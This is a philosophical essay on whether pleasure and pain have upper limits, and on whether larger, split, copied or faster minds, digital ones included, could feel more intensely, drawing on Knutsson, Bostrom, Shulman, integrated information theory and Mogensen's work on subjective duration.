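A correspondent offered Knutsson a more careful version of the dessert example. Two experiences include the same ache, and one also includes the taste of a dessert. The one with the dessert seems better, and it still seems better when the ache is removed from both, although the other experience is then undisturbed. Knutsson replies that a dessert which relieved no boredom, hunger or sadness might not have improved the experience in the first place. His reply is consistent, but people who don't already accept the ceiling have little reason to believe it.

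A stronger objection is based on how much better one experience feels than another. Suppose a calm person who notices no disturbance is really 2 units below the undisturbed level, which is the supposed ceiling. If a great joy feels 10 units better than that calm, it must be 8 units above the ceiling. Knutsson points out that this requires measuring the differences between experiences, when we may only be able to rank them. He also suggests that the unnoticed disturbance may be large, so the calm person might be 10 or more units below the ceiling.

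The second reply makes the theory hard to test, because if unnoticed disturbances can be as large as the theory needs, no pleasure, however great, could count against it. Knutsson claims only that the ceiling remains a reasonable contender, which is true, but partly because of this difficulty.

### Joy, orgasm, drugs and ecstatic seizures

Psychologists use "arousal" to mean how activated someone's body and mind are. Terror and delight both involve high arousal, so one experience can be stronger than another without being more pleasant. Someone who believes pleasure has a ceiling can say that intense pleasures are more arousing than calm ones but no more pleasant.

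This is fairly convincing for some kinds of joy. A mother whose lost child turns up safe may shake and cry as nobody does on a quiet evening at home, but much of what she feels is arousal, and much of the rest is relief from terror. Knutsson notes that Schopenhauer thought all pleasure was a contrast with something bad. A joy that follows nothing bad, such as an old friend's surprise visit on a quiet evening, is a better counterexample to the ceiling. Its defenders must say either that the evening was already less pleasant than it seemed or that the visit made it livelier but no more pleasant. The second answer is not absurd, since people sometimes prefer contentment to excitement.

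Orgasm is harder to explain in this way. Arousal is already high just before it, yet most people find the orgasm itself much more pleasant. The pleasure also can't consist only in satisfying a desire, because the desire is still gone a few minutes later, when the pleasure has faded. The best reply is that an orgasm briefly drives out every other thought, while tiredness and thoughts of tomorrow's errands soon return. But people can have an orgasm with a cramp in one foot and still find it more pleasant than the calm that follows. This is probably the strongest objection to the ceiling, because both experiences are common and they occur only minutes apart, so comparing them depends less on memory.

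Drugs give mixed evidence. Heroin users can feel bliss while drowsy and barely moving, so euphoria is not just arousal. This fits Epicurus's view fairly well, because heroin relieves pain and worry. Cocaine fits it less well, since people may feel euphoric and crave more at the same time, and craving is a disturbance. Thisdell has tried 5-MeO-DMT, which other users found enormously intense. He told Knutsson that it felt no better than the closest he had come to being undisturbed. Perhaps the drug makes experience far more intense without making it more pleasant than deep calm. But Thisdell also believes that pleasure does not exist, and Knutsson warns that people's theories can distort their reports of what they feel.

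In an ecstatic seizure, abnormal electrical activity in the brain causes a few seconds of bliss. The bliss does not come from eating, drinking or getting anything the person wanted, so it looks like a pure addition to how they felt before. One woman described an immense joy "above physical sensations", which seems to be much more than the absence of a complaint. But the bliss could still be nothing more than the loss of disturbances. In Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*, Prince Myshkin's doubts and anxieties suddenly vanish before a seizure, leaving a serene and harmonious joy. Someone who accepts the ceiling can say that the seizure briefly shuts down whatever produces unease in the brain, so the person is undisturbed for the first time in their life.

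An opponent will answer that nobody would give up ten years of life to be free of everyday worries for a few seconds. That seems right if everyday worries are as mild as most of us think. We might learn more from experienced meditators who also have ecstatic seizures. If Knutsson is right, a seizure cannot improve an experience by more than the disturbance it removes, so people who are already deeply calm should gain little. If they found the seizure far better than their deepest calm, the ceiling would be hard to believe in. Such people must be very rare, and they would have to compare the two states from memory.

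### Why pain would have no matching limit

Even if pleasure has a ceiling, that alone doesn't limit how bad an experience can feel. Let *D* be the total disturbance in an experience, and let −*D* be how good the experience feels. *D* cannot be less than zero, so no experience feels better than 0, but *D* can be as large as we like. Thisdell proposes a scale of this kind, which runs from 0 down through −1 and −2, and thinks it has a top but "potentially no hedonic floor".

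If some experiences are undisturbed, they rank highest whatever numbers we assign to the scale. But Thisdell thinks that every conscious experience contains some disturbance. If so, experiences could get closer and closer to zero disturbance without reaching it, and the ceiling would be a real limit only if disturbance has a true zero and can be measured, not just ranked.

Epicurus offered the comfort that extreme pain is brief, which Cicero mocked as the slogan "Short if it's strong, light if it's long." The claim limits how long a severe pain lasts, but not how severe it can be. Even if a pain's intensity multiplied by its duration could never exceed some fixed amount, a pain could be a thousand times as intense if it lasted a thousandth as long. Cluster headache is also evidence against the claim, because its severe attacks can last for hours.

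The main alternative is that pleasure and pain are symmetrical, so that the best experiences are as far above a neutral point as the worst are below it. Moen's view that pleasure and pain are opposite directions on one dimension does not imply this, since the dimension could extend further in one direction than the other. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's survey found the same typical ratio for pleasure as for pain, but this does not imply symmetry either, because the answers would have been the same if everyone's pleasures were a tenth as strong as their pains.

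One reason to expect pain to be capable of greater intensity than pleasure is that an animal can lose all its future offspring to a single bite from a predator, while no single meal or mating can gain it as many. If feelings were proportional to what is at stake, the worst pains would be much stronger than the best pleasures. But selection may only require that feelings rank outcomes correctly, in which case they need not be proportional to anything. Even if pain can be more intense, pleasure could still rise well above the neutral point, up to a limit set by the brain.

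If Epicurus and Knutsson are right about pleasure, no being could be a utility monster by rising from contentment to ecstasy. But a being in extreme pain might still gain enormously from relief, and if pain has no limit, neither does the possible gain from relieving it.

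## Whether larger minds could feel more intensely

If nothing in the nature of pain limits it, any limit must come from the minds that feel it. A human brain can produce only so many impulses per second, but a brain ten times as large could produce about ten times as many. Perhaps, then, a large enough mind could feel a pain or a pleasure stronger than any level we care to name. We can set out the argument as follows:

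1. Felt intensity grows with some quantity, such as the number of active nerve cells, and would pass any level if there were enough of that quantity.
2. However much of the quantity we specify, some possible mind has more.
3. So whatever level of felt intensity we specify, some possible mind can exceed it.

If both premises are true, felt intensity has no uniform bound. But Premise 1 requires more than intensity increasing with each extra cell, because a pain might keep getting worse in this way without ever reaching some fixed level.

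### Whether more brain means more feeling

The evidence for premise 1 comes mostly from comparing brain activity during stronger and weaker pains, not from comparing brains of different sizes. If intensity is a fraction, as on a share account, brain size does not affect it.

We can test the fraction view by imagining a brain with 100 pain cells, of which 30 are firing. If intensity is the fraction of cells that fire, removing the 70 silent cells would more than triple the pain, even though the active cells fire exactly as before. That is hard to believe, so the number of active cells seems to matter more than the fraction. But a brain that grew with 1,000 pain cells might not feel ten times as much pain as one that grew with 100, because the cells that receive the signals might develop to respond less to each one, just as each answer counts for less in a poll of 1,000 people than in a poll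 of 100.

Behaviour would not reveal whether this had happened. Suppose an engineer connects two copies of a brain to one body, and both send signals to the muscles at full strength. The body would react too strongly to a pinprick. The engineer could restore normal behaviour by making the pain milder in each brain or by weakening the signals to the muscles, and an observer could not tell which the engineer had done.

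Much of a brain may also have little to do with how strongly it feels. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that a lot of the human cortex processes fine visual detail, yet blind people seem to be just as aware as people with perfect sight. A report by the research organisation Rethink Priorities concluded that, across species, some aspects of cognitive sophistication seem to go with a wider range of intensity and others with a narrower one. This conclusion is a judgement, since the report found no good objective measure of how intense an animal's pleasures and pains are.

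Reducing Suffering's *Is Brain Size Morally Relevant?* notes that big brains are not just many copies of little brains. But we can imagine a system that does consist of copies, and ask whether it would feel more intensely than a single copy would.

### Two brains in the same pain

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) argues that two brains in exactly the same conscious state produce two experiences rather than one. If copying a brain in severe pain added no experience, the copy's pain would give us no reason to object to making it. And if the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thinks likely, every possible human brain state almost certainly exists somewhere already, so on the one-experience view nobody could cause any new pain.

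The philosopher Arnold Zuboff defended the one-experience view. He imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, with surgeons swapping the brains' parts piece by piece until all the matter has changed places. At no point would you move from one end to the other, so Zuboff concluded that you must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about which brain is which, and that there can be two experiences throughout.

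Each of the two brains is in the same state as it would be if the other did not exist, which is a reason to doubt that they share a single pain of twice the strength. If copies strengthened a pain, your headache would get worse whenever someone on another planet copied your brain, and you could not notice, because nothing in your own brain would have changed.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Carl Shulman tentatively propose that running a conscious program twice produces "twice as much" experience, with exactly the same character. They treat the strength of a pleasure or pain as part of an experience's quality, separate from its quantity, so on this view copying a mind doesn't make any of its pains more intense.

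### Whether splitting a brain divides its intensity

Copies add up differently if they start out as one mind. Bostrom assumes that a computer running a suitable program would have experiences, and describes how to turn one such computer into two:

1. The computer runs the program on copper wires.
2. We imagine a plane running lengthwise through every wire, which no current happens to cross.
3. We slide a thin sheet of insulation into each wire along that plane.
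4. We move the two halves apart.

There is one experience at the start and two at the end. Bostrom argues that the second appears at step 3, because only then does it become possible for the two halves of the wires to compute different things. Before that, if something had blocked the upper half of a wire, the current would have flowed around it through the lower half.

It is strange that a sheet that stops no current would double the amount of pain in the world. One reply is that splitting the computer divides the pain. Each half has half the copper, so a pain of 10 might become two pains of 5. If so, we could join computers to make pains stronger, and a computer with thick enough wires could feel a pain of any strength, which would make Premise 1 true.

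But the thickness of the wires makes no difference to what the computer does. Each half runs the same program as the whole did and would give the same answer if we asked how much pain it was in. If the reply is right, its pain has halved without any change in its beliefs, memories or desires. Anyone who assumes, as Bostrom does, that experience depends on computation should therefore reject the reply. Someone who thinks experience depends on the physical material can accept it, but then has to accept that thicker wires would make the computer's pain more intense.

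Real brains provide little evidence. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. In some experiments the halves then act like separate centres of consciousness, but patients' everyday lives change little, which would be surprising if all their feelings had become half as strong. But a split brain is a poor match for Bostrom's computer, because the two halves of a brain do different things.

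In *Sentience and brain size*, the essayist Brian Tomasik (2009) found it hard to decide how much moral weight to give a large brain. A larger brain could deserve more weight even if its pains were no stronger. In a note he added in 2012, Tomasik called Bostrom's thought experiment compelling, but also felt that what matters most is the unified experience of a single organism.

### Fractions of an experience

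Bostrom also considers separating the computer gradually, by insulating one component at a time. At first only single logic gates exist in duplicate, and a gate is far too simple to feel anything. Once the duplicated part is large enough to produce an experience, there are two of that experience and one of everything else. There could be two toothaches and one view of the room, for example. Each toothache would be complete and just as strong as before.

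A different case involves a computer built from unreliable gates, each of which gives the correct output 99% of the time. On a lucky run, every gate responds correctly and the computer goes through the same steps as a reliable one. As the gates become less reliable, their outputs approach pure chance, and at that point even a run that happens to go through the right steps no longer counts as running the program. Bostrom thinks it would be arbitrary to say that experience vanishes at some exact level of reliability. He suggests that intermediate levels can produce a fractional number of experiences, such as 0.85 of one.

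He considers calling this fraction the "intensity" of the experience, but warns that the word is misleading. An intense pain feels different from a mild one, whereas 0.3 units of a migraine would feel exactly like a whole migraine. It would be less pain only in the sense that one person having a migraine is less pain than two people having one.

Fractional experiences are hard to make sense of, and Bostrom allows that we could instead call it indeterminate whether the program is running. Either way, making the parts more reliable or more numerous does not make a pain feel stronger. If a larger mind can feel more intensely, it must do something the smaller mind does not.

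### Integrated information

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, uses a quantity called Φ (phi) that depends on how the parts of a system work together. Suppose a lamp lights only when exactly one of two switches is on. If each switch is equally likely to be on or off, knowing the position of one doesn't help us predict whether the lamp is lit, but knowing both settles it. To measure this kind of joint influence throughout a system, we calculate how much each group of units narrows down the system's previous and next states beyond what the group's parts do separately. A group that adds something forms a "distinction", and distinctions whose causes or effects overlap form "relations". Φ is the sum of the scores for all the distinctions and relations.

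*Upper bounds for integrated information* (Zaeemzadeh and Tononi, 2024) calculates how large these scores can get. A system of *N* units has 2ᴺ − 1 possible distinctions, one for each group of units. Any set of distinctions might form a relation, so the number of possible relations grows far faster.

| Units | Possible distinctions | Possible relations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 127 |
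| 4 | 15 | 32,767 |
| 5 | 31 | About 2 billion |
| 10 | 1,023 | About 10³⁰⁸ |

A group's score cannot exceed the number of connections between it and the units it affects. Φ is therefore finite for any finite system. The scores of all the distinctions add up to at most (*N*²/2) × 2ᴺ. No system with more than one unit can reach this figure, because groups that share units limit one another's scores. In the small systems that Zaeemzadeh and Tononi analyzed, the highest total still grew roughly in proportion to 2ᴺ, and the total for relations grew much faster.

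Φ thus has a limit for each size of system but no limit over all sizes, as premise 2 requires. But a large system can have a high Φ only if it stays unified. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi note that large systems with noisy parts or "fault lines" break down into many small ones, each with a very low Φ. They expect this to happen in computers of any size and in much of the brain, but they conjecture that a densely connected region towards the back of the cortex has an enormous Φ.

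Even a system with an enormous Φ need not feel strong pains. In integrated information theory, Φ corresponds to how much consciousness there is. Oizumi, Amari and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Integrated Information from the Decoding Perspective*, similarly expect integrated information to reflect a brain's level of consciousness. The structure of the distinctions and relations corresponds to how the experience feels. The strength of a pain is part of how it feels, so it should depend on that structure. A hiker looking at a mountain range may have a richer experience than someone doubled up with a kidney stone, and perhaps a higher Φ, without feeling anything nearly as strong. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists as an open question whether pains of the same intensity could differ in how conscious they are.

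Treating Φ as felt intensity would also have absurd results. Each extra unit roughly squares the number of possible relations, so if pain grew the same way, one more nerve cell could make a person's pains vastly worse. We could avoid this by taking the logarithm of Φ twice, which would make intensity grow roughly in proportion to the number of units, but the theory gives no reason to do so. Bostrom and Shulman reject integrated information theory altogether because it allows a system to have any amount of consciousness regardless of its psychological abilities.

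### Why each mind has a maximum

Premise 2 is about what larger minds could have. Physics gives a reason to think that any one mind has a limit. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein argued that a sphere of radius *R* with total energy *E* can hold no more than this many bits of information:

2π*RE*/(ħ*c* ln 2)

Here *c* is the speed of light, ħ is a constant from quantum mechanics, and *E* includes the energy of the sphere's mass. For a sphere with the size and mass of a human brain, the limit is about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. A brain of that size and mass therefore has at most about 2^(2.6 × 10⁴²) distinguishable states, which is finite but far more than any brain is likely to use.

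By the same reasoning, any mind of finite size and energy has finitely many distinguishable states. If the intensity of its experience depends only on its state, and all intensities can be ranked, then at least one of those states produces the most intense experience that mind can have.

If this argument is sound, Kant was wrong that a sensation can always get weaker, because if only finitely many intensities are possible, one of them must be the weakest above zero, just as one must be the strongest.

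The assumption that intensity depends only on the state is open to question. In quantum mechanics, a system can be in any of infinitely many blends of its distinguishable states, because blends vary continuously. Intensity still has a maximum if small changes in the blend make only small changes in intensity, because the blends of finitely many states form a closed and bounded set, and a continuous function always reaches a highest value on such a set. If experience depends on a stretch of brain activity instead of a single moment, the number of possible sequences in a limited time is still finite, because a system with limited energy can pass through only a limited number of distinguishable states per second. Philosophers who think that a pain's intensity depends on what caused it have a better objection, because they can deny that the state of the brain determines how strong the pain is.

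Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't set a single limit for minds of all sizes. A sphere with twice the radius and twice the energy can hold four times as many bits, so a larger mind can have more states and perhaps a higher maximum intensity.

The argument also doesn't establish how high any of these maximums are, because Bekenstein's formula limits a mind's resolution and not its range.

### Signal delay and the largest possible mind

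If larger minds can feel more intensely, a limit on the size of a single mind could also limit the intensity of its experience. The parts of a mind presumably have to affect one another to share an experience, and signals take time to travel between them. The fastest human nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres per second. If a signal must be able to cross the whole mind within a tenth of a second, a mind with human nerves could be up to about 10 metres wide. With signals travelling at the speed of light, it could be up to about 30,000 kilometres wide, more than twice the width of the Earth.

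A time limit of this kind would lead to a uniform bound on intensity, at least for minds that obey our laws of physics. Every mind that could meet the limit would fit inside a region of some fixed size. Such a region can hold only so much energy before it collapses into a black hole, so it has a limited number of possible states. If felt intensity depended only on the region's state, there would be a maximum intensity that any of those minds could feel, although we would not know how strong it was.

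But nothing shows that an experience has to form within a tenth of a second. A mind as wide as the solar system might take hours to form a single pain, because even light takes hours to cross it. The delay would limit how quickly the mind could feel, but not how strongly. The expansion of the universe probably limits how much matter can stay in contact, so there may be a largest mind that anyone could build. But a uniform bound has to cover every possible mind, including minds in universes with different physical laws.

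### Minds designed for a wider range of feeling

Engineers could try to produce stronger feelings without building a larger mind. Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways digital minds might get more wellbeing than humans from the same resources. Several of these, such as costing less to run or having desires that are easy to satisfy, don't involve intensity. Engineers might also remove boredom and tolerance, which would let a mind spend more time near its maximum intensity without raising that maximum.

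Shulman and Bostrom's proposal about intensity, which they call "hedonic range", is that engineers might create a mind whose pleasures are as rewarding as our worst torments are awful. If human pain is already more intense than human pleasure, because severe pain was more useful in evolution, such a mind would not need any feeling stronger than those humans have. Shulman and Bostrom also think that bliss or misery entirely outside human experience might be possible, though they call the idea speculative. Their evolutionary argument supports this idea only weakly, because it gives a reason why our pleasures may be weaker than pleasures could be, but no estimate of how much stronger they could get.

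They consider the objection that a pleasure that takes up a mind's whole attention is already as intense as any pleasure can be. They reply that a larger mind might be "more conscious" and contain "a greater amount" of maximally intense experience. This reply accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that intensity has a limit, and appeals instead to the amount of experience, which does not.

The essay *experience size* argues that experiences can differ in size as well as in how intensely pleasant they are. For example, a warm bath may feel no more intensely pleasant on each patch of skin than a warm footbath, but the bath covers more skin. If larger minds had larger experiences, one of them might be a utility monster even if its pleasures were no more intense than ours. Size and intensity are not always easy to separate. A scald over a whole arm seems both larger and more intense than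 a scald on one finger.

Shulman and Bostrom also ask what size of mind would produce the most wellbeing from a given amount of resources. The answer is a few giant minds if wellbeing grows faster than the resources needed to build a mind, and vast numbers of tiny minds if it grows more slowly. They think it would be a suspicious coincidence if the best size were close to that of a human mind. They may be right, but a giant mind could have more wellbeing than we do because its experiences were larger or more varied, even if none of them were more intense.

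*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that Shulman and Bostrom conflate the wellbeing of a single being with that of a population. They define a "super-beneficiary" as a single being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing, but the first reason they give for expecting such beings is that digital minds could copy themselves quickly. Fast copying would make a population collectively better off without changing how much any member could feel.

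### Forecasts of collective welfare

The same distinction matters for a survey that may seem to predict extremely intense digital minds. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in early 2025 about computer systems capable of subjective experience. According to *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026), one question was how long after the first digital mind the "collective welfare capacity" of all digital minds would take to match that of a thousand, a million, a billion or a trillion humans. The median estimate for a billion humans was within five years.

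A billion digital minds, each with the same capacity as one person, would make that forecast true. Caviola and Saad asked participants to consider only minds with at least roughly human capacity, so the forecast does not require any of them to feel more intensely than we do. They caution that their sample probably includes too many people who consider digital minds likely or important.

Shiller avoids some of the difficulty by estimating the number of digital minds separately from their welfare. He thinks there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s, but he defines them by traits such as stable goals and general intelligence, and does not require them to feel anything.

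Caviola and Saad also asked about individual minds with more than a thousand times a human's welfare capacity. Most survey participants doubted that such minds would contribute much to total welfare within ten years of the first digital mind. Even this question does not isolate intensity, because a mind might have that capacity through larger or faster experiences instead of stronger ones.

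## Whether faster minds feel more

A computer simulating a brain might run a thousand or a million times faster than the brain itself. Andreas Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), notes that electronic circuits can send signals millions of times faster than nerve cells and change state billions of times faster. Shulman and Bostrom give this speed as one reason digital minds might have far more wellbeing than we do. But a fast mind might fit more pain into an hour without any of that pain being more intense.

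### One pain at two speeds

Suppose a simulated person has a steady pain of intensity 5 for 60 seconds, and we then run the same simulation 1,000 times faster. The episode now takes 0.06 seconds by the clock, but its subjective duration, which is how long it feels, is presumably still 60 seconds, because the person goes through all the same thoughts and sensations. We usually calculate the total amount of pain by adding up its intensity over time, which assumes that intensity has a ratio scale. For a steady pain, this means multiplying intensity by duration, so the total depends on which duration we use.

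| | Original speed | 1,000 times faster, if subjective duration counts | 1,000 times faster, if clock duration counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity at each moment | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total pain | 300 | 300 | 0.3 |
| Pain per clock second | 5 | 5,000 | 5 |

If the fast simulation kept the person in pain for a full minute by the clock, the total would be 300,000 on the subjective view and 300 on the clock view.

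Intensity, in the top row, is the same in every column, so the choice between the two durations affects only the quantity of experience. On the subjective view, a fast mind could be a utility monster even if it never felt anything stronger than a toothache. Whether speed could also change intensity is a separate question.

### What subjective duration could be

How long we believe a pain lasted is different from how long it felt. Mogensen imagines someone who is in pain for six minutes but always believes it was five. The false belief doesn't make the pain any less bad. Psychologists have found that people's reports of how fast time passes are unrelated to their estimates of how long a sound lasts, at least for sounds of up to half a minute. In an earlier version of *Welfare and felt duration*, Mogensen (2023) adds that people with depression tend to feel that time drags but estimate durations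 about as well as anyone else.

This research concerns time that feels unusually slow or fast. A mind that always ran 1,000 times faster than ours would be used to that speed, so time would seem normal to it. Mogensen therefore suggests finding out what changes in a person when time seems to slow down, and then asking whether some minds always have more of whatever changes.

How long an event seems to last may depend on how much conscious thought accompanies it. The philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips developed this idea to explain why people in accidents often report that time slowed down. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour said that the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, though it took a few seconds. On this theory, the student's thoughts sped up, so the skid seemed long by comparison. Phillips thinks we are directly aware of our thoughts speeding up.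 Arstila thinks we notice it indirectly, for example because we can shift our attention or react more quickly than usual.

Of 28 fighter pilots who had ejected from their aircraft, 15 reported that time seemed to slow down. Chess Stetson and colleagues tested the effect by dropping volunteers from a platform while they watched a display that alternated slightly too fast to read. The volunteers could read it no better while falling, although they later judged that their own falls had lasted longer than other people's. Stetson's team concluded that the slowing happens in memory. Arstila and Phillips can also accept the result, because thought could speed up without vision becoming sharper.

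The theory is difficult to apply to minds unlike ours because there is no obvious unit for an amount of thought. It also matters whether the mind's surroundings speed up with it. If we run a simulated person and their simulated surroundings 1,000 times faster, the person thinks as much during each simulated event as before. If we speed up only the person, and they watch our world through a camera, they think 1,000 times as much during a one-minute event.

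Karl Ernst von Baer suggested a different answer in the nineteenth century, and the philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme has defended a version of it more recently. On their view, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and an event feels longer if it takes up more frames. At ten frames per second, our 60-second pain would contain 600 frames. The fast version would also contain 600, so it would feel just as long.

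Some evidence suggests that perception works in frames. In one experiment, people watched a stream of vertical lines in which some lines were offset to one side. Two offsets in opposite directions cancelled out if they came within 450 milliseconds of each other. But when offsets came at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two cancelled, although the last two were closer together. This suggests that the brain had finished one frame and started another by the third offset. Other researchers link frames to a brain rhythm of 8 to 12 cycles per second, and one team made people judge durations as longer or shorter by speeding up or slowing down this rhythm with a weak current. The two findings suggest frame rates of about two and ten per second, so at least one of these probably isn't the frame rate of experience as a whole.

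Geoffrey Lee (2013), in *Subjective Duration*, denies that a long stretch of experience has any felt length of its own. He thinks that at each moment we have a single experience that presents a short stretch of time all at once, and that a stream of consciousness is just a series of these experiences. On this view, a five-minute pain feels long only in that it seems long when we look back on it.

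Lee imagines two people, Quickly and Slowly. A one-second sound seems as long to Slowly as a two-second sound seems to Quickly. If both have equally strong pains for five minutes, the pain may seem longer to Slowly afterwards. But their pains were the same at every moment, so Lee concludes that the pains themselves may not differ in any way that matters.

Lee admits that this is hard to accept. If someone made a pain seem short in retrospect, few of us would think they had made the pain itself less bad. People in agony may also be too disoriented to have any impression of how long it lasted. Lee accepts these consequences because he thinks the alternatives fit the evidence worse. For example, an unexpected sound can seem to last longer than it did, but a light flickering at the same time doesn't appear to slow down, as it should if all our experiences shared one subjective clock.

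### Whether animals live at different speeds

In a 2020 report for Rethink Priorities, Jason Schukraft argued that some animals probably have more moments of experience per second of clock time than others. He thought it about 70% likely that some animals spend at least half of their waking lives experiencing things at least twice as fast as some others. He thought that songbirds and honeybees have two to ten times as many moments of experience per second as humans, and that typical rates across all animals differ by no more than a factor of a hundred.

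Schukraft's evidence includes reaction times and birdsong. The smallest land mammals react about 17 times as fast as the largest, but many fast reactions are reflexes that do not depend on feeling. Zebra finch calls have patterns that repeat every two milliseconds or less, which is probably too fast for human ears to pick out. If a finch consciously hears such detail, time might pass more slowly for it than for us, or it might just be good at hearing finch calls. Schukraft compares the second possibility to a native speaker, who can follow rapid speech that a learner cannot, even though time doesn't pass more slowly for the native speaker.

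Researchers have collected far more data on flickering lights. The lowest rate at which a flashing light looks steady is called the critical flicker-fusion frequency. It is about 60 flashes per second (60 Hz) for humans, 146 Hz for the pied flycatcher (a small songbird), and 15 Hz for the leatherback turtle. If felt time were proportional to this rate, an hour would contain almost ten times as much experience for the flycatcher as for the turtle.

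Rethink Priorities' *Does critical flicker-fusion frequency track the subjective experience of time?*, also by Schukraft, gives a probability of only about 40% that these rates even roughly track felt time under ideal conditions. One reason for doubt is that our rate falls in dim light, yet time doesn't speed up for us when we enter a dark room. Schukraft replies that an animal's highest rate in any lighting could still be some evidence of its fastest possible experience. But this measure would be of little use for animals that live in the dark or rely on smell or hearing.

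Some of the measurements don't involve experience. Researchers often record electrical responses in the eye, and an eye can respond to a flicker that the animal doesn't notice. Tests in which animals choose between steady and flickering lights often give lower figures.

We can also explain the differences between species without mentioning felt time. According to the University of Galway's *Fast paced lives demand faster vision*, a 2026 study across the animal kingdom found that flying animals and predators that chase agile prey see much faster than slow or sedentary animals. Trinity College Dublin's *Some animals "see the world" more quickly than others* adds that fast vision uses more energy, so animals evolve it only where it is clearly useful. A fly could benefit from fast vision even if that vision triggered only reflexes. Schukraft makes this point about the tsetse fly, whose rate of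 145 Hz almost equals the flycatcher's but whose behaviour is probably mostly hard-wired.

Clinton Haarlem, who led the 2026 study, found in his thesis that flicker-fusion rates also vary substantially among healthy people but are stable in each person. If these rates tracked felt time, some people would experience noticeably more of it each day than others. That isn't impossible, but it would be surprising if nobody had noticed it in conversation or music.

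### Mogensen's case against subjective duration

Even if some minds have more subjective time than others, that might not affect how bad their pains are. Mogensen argues that subjective duration stops seeming important once we say what it consists in. He applies this argument to the theories he finds most plausible, those based on thoughts and on frames.

He sees no reason why a pain should be worse if it feels long only because many thoughts accompany it. The thoughts may make the pain worse by drawing attention to it or by making the person expect disaster, but they probably do so by making it more intense, and their speed alone seems irrelevant.

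Mogensen objects to measuring pain by the number of frames it contains, because experience could also be continuous. If a pain consists of frames, a pain with more frames seems to contain more pain. But a continuous mind might have no frames, infinitely many, or one unbroken frame for as long as it stayed conscious. If it has one, counting frames implies that eight hours of agony would be no worse for it than one second. The other two possibilities also lead to absurd comparisons.

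He then considers whether frames might matter because there are gaps between them. Suppose each frame of pain lasts 20 milliseconds and is followed by 80 milliseconds in which the person feels nothing. If faster processing fit more frames of the same length into each second, pain could fill the whole second instead of a fifth of it, so it could become at most five times as bad. In general, if frames last *x* milliseconds and gaps last *y*, the limit is 1 + *y*/*x*. A millionfold increase would require us to be unconscious for all but a millionth of our waking lives. On this account, the pain also gets worse because it fills more clock time, not because its subjective duration increases.

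Mogensen's argument is convincing about the speed of thought, but less so about frames. Continuous minds have no frames to count, so we can't measure every mind's pain by counting frames, but the count could still matter for minds that have them. If Bostrom is right that two brains in the same painful state contain twice as much pain as one, the number of experiences matters when they happen side by side. Someone could reasonably hold that it also matters when they happen one after another within the same second. They would still need a way to compare minds that have frames with minds that don't.

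In *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, a summary of his argument, Mogensen gives a probability of 10–30% that differences in subjective time between animals matter morally, compared with Schukraft's 70%. His estimate is lower because he doubts that the differences matter, not because he is more doubtful that they exist. His view would make flycatchers and fast digital minds less important relative to turtles.

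### The speeded-up simulation

When they think about simulations, many people find it obvious that subjective duration matters. Mogensen imagines that tiny probes record every brain process of a woman called Simone throughout her life. After her death, computers use the recordings to simulate her whole life, sometimes in less than an hour and sometimes over decades. Suppose the simulations are conscious. Each simulated Simone has the same childhood, headaches and holidays, and none can tell how fast she is running. It seems their lives must feel equally good or bad. If so, how much clock time their pains take can't matter.

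Mogensen asks what it means for two experiences to be indistinguishable when they unfold over time. To compare them, we have to decide which moments of one to pair with which moments of the other. If we pair moments by the clock, the lives are easy to tell apart, because half an hour after the start one Simone may be middle-aged while another is a newborn. Pairing them by subjective time makes the lives indistinguishable, as we wanted, but only by assuming that subjective time is the right measure.

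We could avoid choosing by saying that two experiences are indistinguishable if there is any one-to-one pairing of their moments in which the paired moments feel alike. Mogensen thinks this definition fails for simple pains. Suppose a mind with almost no memory feels a continuous, perfectly steady pain for one second, and another feels the same pain for two. If we pair each moment *t* of the shorter pain with moment 2*t* of the longer one, every moment of each pain has exactly one partner, and partners feel the same. The two pains therefore count as indistinguishable, but surely the two-second pain is worse, so pains that are indistinguishable in this sense need not be equally bad.

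A commenter on Mogensen's summary objected that a one-to-one pairing is a poor test of sameness. The numbers from 0 to 1 can be paired this way with the numbers from 0 to 2, even though the two ranges are different. Mogensen answered that his test is stricter because it also requires the moments in each pair to feel alike.

A better reply for defenders of subjective duration is that Mogensen's example depends on time being continuous, so that one second and two seconds both contain infinitely many moments, which can be paired one to one. A digital computer works in steps. If the one-second pain takes a billion steps and the two-second pain takes two billion, their steps can't be paired this way, whereas the steps of Simone's lives can, because each life takes the same number. Defenders could therefore say that two experiences are equally bad if their steps can be paired one to one. Mogensen's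 example doesn't refute this principle, but the principle doesn't cover continuous minds, and it assumes that time between steps doesn't count.

Mogensen also considers the argument that experience depends only on computation, and that computation is the same at any speed. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, specifies the order of its steps but not how long each one takes. He thinks this is a limitation of the model rather than a fact about minds, because real thinking takes time and a full theory of it has to explain how much. A full theory does have to explain this, but it could explain how long a pain takes without implying that a slower pain is worse.

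Another commenter questioned whether a slower computer has longer experiences at all. Lowering a processor's clock speed makes it wait longer between steps, but does not slow the signals travelling through it. Suppose a simulation has a billion steps, each needing a nanosecond (a billionth of a second) of activity. With no waiting, it takes one second. If the processor starts a step only once every 1,000 nanoseconds, the simulation takes about 17 minutes, but the activity still adds up to one second. If the simulated person feels pain only during the activity, the slow run contains no more pain than the fast one, even when measured in real time.

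This would mean that Simone's lives could be equally good or bad even if Mogensen is right that clock time is what matters. He acknowledges that someone might say this if experience has gaps. This argument wouldn't apply to a simulation that ran faster because its circuits were faster, since each step would then take less active time.

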